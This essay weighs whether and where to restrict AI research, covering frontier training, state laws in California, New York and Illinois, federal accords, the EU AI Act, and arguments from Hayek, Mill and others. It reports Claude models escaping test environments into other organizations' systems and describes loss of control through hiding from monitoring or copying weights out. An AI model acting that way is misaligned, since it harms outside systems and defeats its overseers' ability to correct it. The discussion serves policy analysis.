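# Should AI research be restricted, and where should the line be drawn?

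## What counts as AI research, and what it means to restrict it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is work meant to find out how to build or understand AI systems. It ranges from writing a proof on a whiteboard to training a new model in a large data center, and it includes the tests developers run before they let anyone else use a system. The field began in the 1950s, and for most of its history hardly any laws dealt specifically with this research. Legislators have begun to write such laws because some of the people closest to the technology think advanced systems could help attackers build biological weapons or cripple computer networks, or could escape human control. These people also think some of this danger may arise while the research is still under way.

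One camp holds that researchers should stay free to build more advanced systems under modest restrictions, such as a duty to report accidents. The other holds that some of this research endangers everybody, including people who never agreed to the risk, and that the law should stop it at a fixed line. The two camps often argue about different things, because "research" can mean several activities and "restrict" can mean anything from requiring paperwork to imposing a criminal ban.

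### Frontier models and loss of control

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast quantity of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process across trillions of words. Researchers call the total number of arithmetic operations used in training the training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws use this total to decide which models they cover.

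In post-training, people or other models grade the model's answers, or a program checks whether its code runs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers don't program the finished model's abilities by hand, and no one can yet reliably identify them from the weights, so developers have to test for them. They give the model standard sets of problems, hire people to try to elicit forbidden behavior (red teaming), have it find and exploit flaws in an isolated computer network, and stage situations in which cheating would help it succeed. A test can prove that the model has an ability, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since a better prompt or a new tool may bring it out later.

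Evaluation environments also don't always contain the models being tested. The AI company Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from these environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

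Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For this to happen, the system must behave in ways its developers do not want, which can happen because training rewards what the graders measured rather than what they had in mind. It must also be able to defeat attempts to control it, for instance by hiding what it does from monitoring software or copying its weights to outside machines. A system that misbehaves but cannot resist control is a faulty product that its developers can switch off. The worry is that more capable models will also be able to resist, and that a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody switches it off. How likely this is remains in dispute, but California law already includes a frontier model evading the control of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk.

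### Four activities under one name

Studying ideas and publishing them produces knowledge, such as a theorem, an analysis of an existing model, or a description of a better training method. Training a model also produces an object, the model's weights. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model, for example to write the company's software, often before anyone outside can use it. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through an online service or through weights that anyone can download.

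In many fields, the law can treat research and products separately fairly easily. A chemist may study a compound and publish its structure, while a company that wants to sell it as a medicine must first satisfy a regulator. This separation works badly at the frontier of AI, mainly because a large training run is both an experiment and the way the product is made. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how a model's average error will fall as training compute grows, but these are little help in predicting which particular abilities will appear at a given size. Developers have to train the model to find out, and the product exists once the run ends. They can then reproduce it by copying a file, whereas an aircraft maker that has flown a prototype still has to build the fleet.

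Internal deployment makes research even harder to separate from product use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code goes into building the next model, so using a finished model can also be a step in research. A rule that takes effect at release covers none of this internal use. Publication and release can also coincide, since posting a model's weights gives other scientists something to study and everyone else a working system.

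A restriction can therefore be severe for one activity and absent for another. A law might forbid a developer from releasing a model but still allow the developer to train, study and use it in-house. Whether such a law "restricts AI research" depends on which of the four activities the speaker means.

### From no restriction to a ban

Current proposals fall along a scale, and its levels differ mainly in who decides whether the work goes ahead.

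| Level | What it asks of the developer | Who decides whether work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Obey the general law | The developer |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, report incidents, admit auditors | The developer |
| Liability | Pay for harm the work causes | The developer, who weighs the possible bill |
| Approval before release | Show that the finished model is safe enough | The developer for training, a regulator for release |
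| License for development | Get permission before training | A regulator |
| Pause | Stop until a date or a condition arrives | Nobody, until the pause ends |
| Ban | Stop, with no end date | The legislature, which has already decided |

"Unrestricted" research, on this scale, is research to which no AI-specific duty applies. Other laws still apply, so a researcher whose program breaks into a hospital's network may face prosecution. "Modest restrictions" are duties that leave the researcher free to proceed, such as disclosure, incident reports and liability for harm. They differ from the restrictions further down the table in that a developer who has met every duty may go ahead even if an official still dislikes the model.

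Some measures are hard to classify under this test. Liability formally leaves the choice with the developer, but a large enough potential bill, or a duty to carry insurance that no insurer will sell, can end a project just as a refusal of permission would. An audit counts as modest if a bad result leads only to publicity or a fine, but not if it can hold up the model.

Amodei himself proposes requiring approval before release. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risk. He compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests, but says a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look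 more like weaponizable nuclear materials and call for harsher measures. Because the blocking power applies to deployment, companies would still decide whether to start a training run.

A pause, unlike a ban, has a condition for ending, and that condition matters more than what the restriction is called. The heads of some AI companies have supported slowing down but have not agreed on when a slowdown should end. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a bill with an explicit condition, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. It would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The bill would thus use a pause to bring about a milder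 restriction, and it would restrict buildings and equipment rather than research directly. If Congress never passed the required laws, the pause would be a ban in practice. As of August 2026, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced further.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute that governs the development of frontier models. Three states have filled part of the gap.

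California acted first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. The transparency report is due before or at deployment, and, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, every frontier developer must publish one regardless of revenue. The heavier duties apply only to large developers. A state department must also consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

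SB 53 applies before a model's release in one respect, since large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. But it sets no conditions for starting a training run. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to carry out a full shutdown in place before training began.

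New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also moved toward the milder model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely tracks California's law, though it gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules.

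New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Training such a model therefore brings a company under the law, although the company's duties concern safety protocols and reports, not the training itself. New York also exempts some academic work and California does not, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, though a wiki is a weak source for a point of law.

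Illinois went a step further in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The new element, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, not whether the model is safe enough to exist. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, along with its disclosure and whistleblower duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for large developers' framework and audit duties. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham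 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three acts form a system. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine see what is in effect a national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states. All three acts count as modest restrictions on the scale above, because none makes training or release depend on an official's permission. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, agrees that transparency was the right place to start but argues that it is time to move past it.

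The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It instructs agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

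The administration's voluntary testing framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The administration finalized it in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and said outsiders could not determine what it covered. If a company believes it cannot in practice release a model without the government's approval, the word "voluntary" is a poor guide to how restrictive the arrangement is, and outsiders have no good way to check while the framework is unpublished.

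On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed another accord with President Trump. Mascellino lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord covers training, which the state laws mostly do not. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

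The accord's name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also confusing. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. That includes software that recommends films. In the debate over restricting research, and in a bill on the subject now before Congress, superintelligence refers only to AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks.

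The European Union has the most extensive binding law, but it exempts much research. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university that builds a model purely to study it can rely on the first exclusion, but a company that intends to sell its model can rely only on the second, and only until release.

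The exemption is also less complete for the company than it looks. Since August 2, 2025 the Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, and it may well learn this before training has finished. The Act also covers some internal deployment. Its preamble treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it in-house in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. This does not include purely internal processes that do neither. It is far from obvious whether a model that writes its developer's research code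 is covered under that wording.

No law described here stops a developer from training a more capable model than any that exists. The first question is whether the law should go beyond modest restrictions for any AI research. If so, the second is where to draw the boundary, which means deciding what work the law covers (the trigger) and what happens to that work (the consequence). A person can support stricter restrictions in principle and still reject every proposed boundary, because one that covers harmless work or misses dangerous work may be worse than none.

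## The case for leaving researchers free

People who oppose strict limits on AI research mostly argue that the limits would do more harm than good. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI research brings large benefits, and nobody can foresee which projects will bring them.
2. The people who write the rules know too little to choose which research to stop.
3. AI does harm when somebody uses it, and the law can deal with the harm there.
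4. Restrictions protect large incumbent companies and hand the lead to rivals who ignore them.

Therefore the law should place only modest restrictions on AI research.

Few defenders rely on all four premises equally, and some of them reject part of the argument that others think decisive.

### Permissionless innovation

The conclusion applies a wider doctrine called permissionless innovation, whose best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute. In 2018 the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published two opposed articles on regulating AI, and Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan wrote the *Counterpoint*. They define permissionless innovation as letting new technology go ahead mostly unhampered and intervening only after something has gone wrong. They contrast it with the precautionary principle, under which governments set limits or bans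 in advance.

Permissionless innovation still leaves many laws in place. O'Sullivan and Thierer would rely on product liability, contract law, class actions and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. They would wait for insurers and competitors to respond to problems, and support narrow new laws only for "truly hard problems". California, New York and Illinois have since gone further by enacting disclosure and audit duties, so people who agree on "modest restrictions" can still disagree about those three laws.

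In 2018, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni took the other side in the *Point* and argued that AI needed regulation. But even he wanted to leave research alone, partly because he thought it would continue around the world whatever the United States did, and partly because nobody could say exactly what counts as AI. His five rules apply only to applications and would ban AI weapons, hold people responsible for what their AI does, make bots disclose that they are not human, protect confidential data, and forbid systems that increase existing bias. O'Sullivan and Thierer thought self-directing AI was still far away.

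### Large benefits that nobody can foresee

O'Sullivan and Thierer point out that the victims of a dangerous drug are easy to see, while people who die because a regulator held up a useful one usually never learn that it existed. They write that the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s caused up to 15,000 deaths. They make the same case for driverless cars, using a model from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. In that model, a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 extra road deaths, and a delay of 25% leads to 112,400.

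They wrote that driverless cars could cut road deaths by up to 90%, and the evidence so far largely supports them. Waymo has since analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But Waymo achieved this in an industry where companies needed permission to operate, not under permissionless innovation. Its regulators could revoke a company's license at any time, and they did revoke the license of Cruise, one of Waymo's main competitors.

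Science is the more relevant case because researchers' freedom is at stake. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study in which a small group of climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI assistant, every participant reported working at least twice as fast, and 31% reported working more than ten times as fast. None fully trusted the assistant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology, chemistry and materials science.

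Saving scientists time does not necessarily add to knowledge, however. About 41% of the scientists in the Codreanu survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can check them, a problem that Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls a validation bottleneck. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on research and 31% a negative one, according to BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026). Almost 60% thought they would fall behind if they did not use it. Aiken and colleagues (2026) think this pressure comes from a system that rewards speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigor. The survey results are compatible, because a tool can save every scientist several hours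 a week and still fill journals with weak papers.

A more serious objection is that all these benefits come from using existing models, while the dispute is over building more capable ones. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of strict limits, has supplied much of the evidence for this objection. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, given at a machine learning conference in July 2026, he said the economic potential of AI "is already there" and does not depend on new capabilities. He thinks unreliability, the work of fitting AI into existing systems, and regulation are holding it back. He expects people to overcome these obstacles over a couple of decades even if the models never improve. New medicines will still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. If he is right, halting work on more capable models would sacrifice much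 less than the total benefit of AI.

Defenders can reply that today's useful models were frontier research only a year or two ago, and that nobody can tell in advance what the next ones will do. In his keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. Three months later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. That a well-informed skeptic did not see this coming is good evidence that neither the benefits nor the dangers of frontier research can be foreseen.

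### What rule-makers cannot know

The classic source for the second premise is the economist Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among people who know their own trade and local conditions. Much of it changes too fast, or is too hard to put into words, for a planner to collect. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. The same applies to research, where a scientist may know that one experiment looks promising and another is a dead end, while a legislator knows neither and will tend to stop the wrong things.

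Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis, who study innovation, make this case with examples from early AI regulation. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), they point out that the European Union's AI Act, as proposed in early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model" or "transformer" (the design behind today's chatbots). Within three years, large language models had become regulators' main concern. Early state laws didn't cover them either, because legislators were worried about bots in election campaigns and bias in hiring.

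Their example from nuclear power is more troubling, because the rules may have made reactors less safe. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favor the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for either efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar danger in AI. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to align with their users' intentions, in which case a limit on model size could block the research that would make AI safe.

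Asking scientists instead of legislators would not solve the problem. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, as Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor recall in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). All of today's frontier models are neural networks, so a regulator who followed expert opinion in those decades would have backed the wrong approach.

Defenders of this premise often cite the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but cannot yet see why they should. By the time they can, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

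Thierer draws mainly on the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he complains that scholars who call for early control rarely explain what it would consist of, and he expects societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they have before. But the other half of the dilemma supports early control, because legislators who wait for clear evidence of harm may have to act against companies and customers who by then depend on the product. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman concludes that the real question is when, not whether, to regulate a new technology (Chesterman, 2023).

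Collingridge himself wanted people to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later, rather than rely on better prediction. Most mistakes in AI research are easy to correct, since a scientist can abandon a bad idea and a company can withdraw a bad product. But publishing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies.

The dilemma is also weaker for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of several decades of experience by the legal scholar Edward Parson, treats catastrophic risks from scientific research as a separate group. His examples are early gene splicing, experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Scientists know least in such cases because they are disturbing some natural process for the first time. But the research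 is also easiest to control, because the researchers are few, know one another and mostly depend on public money that a government can withhold. Parson does not claim this proves such risks manageable. Gene splicing and the colliders caused no catastrophe, but he allows that the scientists may have been lucky.

Frontier AI fits this group only partly. It has few developers, but private investors fund most of the work, so no public funder can stop it by withholding a grant. Parson also lists AI among weakly defined technologies, where a single name covers activities with very different risks and laws tend to restrict too much or too little. That is a good reason to distrust a law against "AI research" in general, but a much weaker reason to distrust a law against one specific, dangerous kind of experiment.

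Hayek's argument has the same limitation. His planner had to direct a whole economy, whereas a legislature that forbids one kind of experiment leaves scientists free to choose any other. Knowledge of frontier training is also less dispersed than the knowledge he had in mind, since a handful of companies hold most of it, and a disclosure law can require them to share some of it with officials. These companies also have reasons not to act on what they know. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves warn that firms will race to market regardless of safety if they gain from being first and do not bear the full cost of an accident.

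They would generally make firms pay for harm after it occurs. This requires a court that can trace the harm and a defendant who can pay for it, and a large enough catastrophe might leave neither. They do accept restrictions in advance for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable". Without this exception their premise would be absurd, but the exception also means that not knowing the risks of a line of research is a reason to leave it unrestricted only until somebody can say fairly precisely how it might go wrong.

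### Regulating use instead of research

*AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest defense of the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world gradually and by familiar routes, as electricity and the internet did. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start to use the products, and organizations slowly adapt to take advantage of them. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly at deployment. If they are right, the speed of research matters fairly little, and the law can concentrate on what people do with the results.

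Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to trick them into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. If the developer makes the model refuse such requests, honest users lose a useful tool, but allowing them also helps thieves. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack without anyone having to judge whether the model is safe. To guard against biological weapons, they likewise favor screening orders for dangerous materials, which also works against attackers who have never used AI.

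They have a similar answer to the fear that a system will pursue its own goals at people's expense. Organizations try new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them from the shop, but its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Several critics reply that AI's slow start is weak evidence about its future. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, researchers at the AI Futures Project expect AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and think the resulting models would make Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do irrelevant. AI can also do harm before anyone deploys it, as when the Claude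 models broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the main contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Both groups agreed that rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also agreed that independent auditors should evaluate systems while developers are still training them, which places a duty on research rather than on use. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improving AI as an example.

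Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting world events. That has held so far, but only just. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a reason to be less confident in the prediction, but it doesn't quite refute it, since people often give to charity willingly.

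Another forecast failed outright. In the joint essay, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with no human input. This evidence shows that even careful observers have underestimated what developers can produce in the laboratory, which is the subject of the dispute about research. It doesn't show that AI will affect the economy quickly.

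Regulating use also requires a lot from governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call for resilience, meaning better defenses for likely targets such as hospitals, schools and power grids, and the ability to recover from an attack. They admit that the US federal government is bad at this work and has done little of it. Finding weaknesses is not enough, because they also have to be fixed. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of software flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

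Still, Kapoor and Narayanan have a strong reply about misuse. Restricting developers means relying on a single defense. Publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so restriction delays misuse by only those months, and a breakthrough that made training cheaper could eliminate the delay. A country that had neglected its other defenses would then be in serious trouble. The reply is weaker against loss of control, because spam filters and DNA screening are designed for attackers of roughly human ability, and supporters of restriction expect AI to surpass that.

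### Incumbents and foreign rivals

The fourth premise combines two complaints. The first is that regulation favors companies that are already large. Lawyers, auditors and license applications cost a startup nearly as much as they cost a large company, which has far more revenue to pay for them. The second, which Narayanan and Kapoor make, is that concentration is dangerous in itself. If thousands of products run on the same model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies are allowed to build frontier models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to do the best safety research.

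This complaint applies strongly to a licensing system, especially one whose conditions the leading companies help to write, but only weakly to a ceiling on how capable any model may be, because a ceiling stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. It also applies somewhat to modest restrictions, since safety reports and audits have fixed costs too, so it separates modest restrictions from severe ones less neatly than its defenders suppose. Restrictions are also not the only cause of concentration, because only a few companies could afford frontier training even if there were no rules.

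Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a ceiling gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centers, but if a university department could train a dangerous model, the government would have to watch university departments. This is a serious objection to a permanent ceiling, but a much weaker one to a brief ceiling.

The second objection is that rivals would continue anyway. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called it a profound mistake. He argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. He wants safety research and testing to proceed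 alongside the development of more capable AI. He also says that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative.

This is hard to reconcile with the third premise. If what matters is how people use AI, a country loses little by being some months behind in the laboratory. Narayanan himself strongly disagreed in his keynote with the idea that the first country to reach some milestone will collect the economic rewards, because those depend on how well a country puts AI to work. Someone who says both that research is harmless until deployment and that losing the research lead would be a disaster needs to explain how the two claims fit together.

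The obvious explanation is that an army or an intelligence agency may be able to use a new capability without waiting for thousands of businesses to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave military AI out of their analysis. This makes Castro's point about national security defensible, but if a model can change the balance of power soon after its training ends, that is also a reason to worry about who trains it and how well they guard it.

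### Which research the argument protects

The premises do not all protect the same research, and each of them leaves some work open to stricter limits.

| Premise | Where it is strongest | Where it leaves room for stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are large and unforeseeable | Basic science and tools for specific fields, where the risks are small | Frontier training, where the next model's extra benefit has to justify its extra risk |
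| Rule-makers know too little | Any law aimed at "AI research" in general | A narrow kind of work whose danger someone can describe in advance |
| Harm comes from use | Theory, published analysis, and models that do nothing until someone deploys them | Tests that can affect outside systems, and AI that improves AI |
| Restrictions help incumbents and rivals | Licenses that only large companies can afford, and bans by one country alone | A ceiling that binds the leading companies and the leading countries together |

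Only the first two premises apply to all research, and neither is decisive on its own. A large expected benefit can still be smaller than the expected loss, and officials who know very little about a field may still know enough to forbid one experiment in it. The third premise would be decisive wherever it applied, but it may not apply to the research people most want to restrict. These objections hardly matter for the great majority of AI work, from theorems to weather models. Its benefits are plausible and its dangers are remote, so the case for leaving researchers alone is very good.

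Defenders of free research make exceptions for extreme risks. O'Sullivan and Thierer allowed in 2018 that "killer robots" and other existential threats might need more serious control. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer said there are better grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Loss of control over an advanced AI system would be catastrophic and might well be irreversible. Experts disagree about whether it is highly probable, but it is far from clear that it must be to justify precaution, since nobody would let an airline sell tickets for a flight with a 5% chance of crashing.

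## Whether there is a right to do dangerous research

The argument for permissionless innovation depends on consequences, so a large enough danger could defeat it. Some defenders of research argue instead that people have a right to investigate the world, and that a government may not stop them merely because it expects a ban to do somewhat more good than harm. On this view, the government has to justify interfering with a project, whether or not the scientist has shown that it will be useful.

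Other people have rights too, however. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have never agreed to the research that might cause it, unlike airplane passengers, who choose to board.

### Where the right comes from

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defense of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it, because they lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is right, and the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged if the opinion is wrong. Governments also make mistakes, and they discover them only if people are free to point them out. A law against publishing research on advanced AI would therefore be hard to correct, because it might suppress the evidence that it was a mistake.

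Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. He argued that the work goes fastest if everyone watches each piece go in and looks for the next one that fits. If one person directs all the others, the group can do no better than that person could alone. Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer research toward useful ends, and he gave an example from his own experience. In January 1945 a BBC program asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. The story supports Polanyi's point about foresight, but it also suggests that research with no foreseeable use can still be dangerous.

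Mill and Polanyi both defended freedom for its benefits rather than as a right. Mill declined to rely on "abstract right" and appealed to utility in the widest sense, while Polanyi cared about how fast science advances. Their arguments support a general rule that researchers are free to pursue a project without justifying it individually, but there could be exceptions for research that threatens the progress the rule serves. Polanyi's argument also fits universities better than frontier AI companies, because his scientists work in full view of one another and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

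International law recognizes a right to freedom in scientific research. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, obliges governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets this to include researchers' freedom to choose their own aims and methods and to work with colleagues abroad. The committee accepts limits on this freedom only if they have a basis in law, promote the general welfare, and are the least restrictive way of achieving their aim. Governments may restrict how scientists do research, particularly to protect the people it affects, but any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification".

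The comment is persuasive authority at most. It is not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, and the United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

### Putting other people at risk

Mill allowed people less freedom to act than to hold opinions. Under his harm principle, society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never solely for the person's own good. He would warn someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, but then let that person take the chance. A driver would not be free to take a busload of strangers across. Mill wrote that "a definite risk of damage" to other people makes an act a matter of morality or law rather than liberty.

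Even speech can lose its protection. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone for saying it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. Thinking harms nobody, and publishing usually does harm only if someone else chooses to act on it. An experiment acts on the world directly, so the freedom to experiment needs a defense beyond Mill's argument for free discussion.

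It is difficult to say how much risk is too much. Many philosophers accept that people have a right not to be endangered, as well as a right not to be harmed. Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, considers someone who exposes another person to serious danger but, by luck, does no harm. A bystander could justifiably have used force to prevent the act, which suggests that it wronged the person it endangered.

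Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so if every small risk violated a right, nobody could drive a car. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions. One counts only risks above some threshold as violations, and the other makes people pay compensation whenever they infringe a right. Both have serious practical problems, and Holm thinks paralysis may be a decisive objection to the right unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. Compensation is especially unpromising for AI, because a catastrophe could destroy both the company that owes the money and the people it owes.

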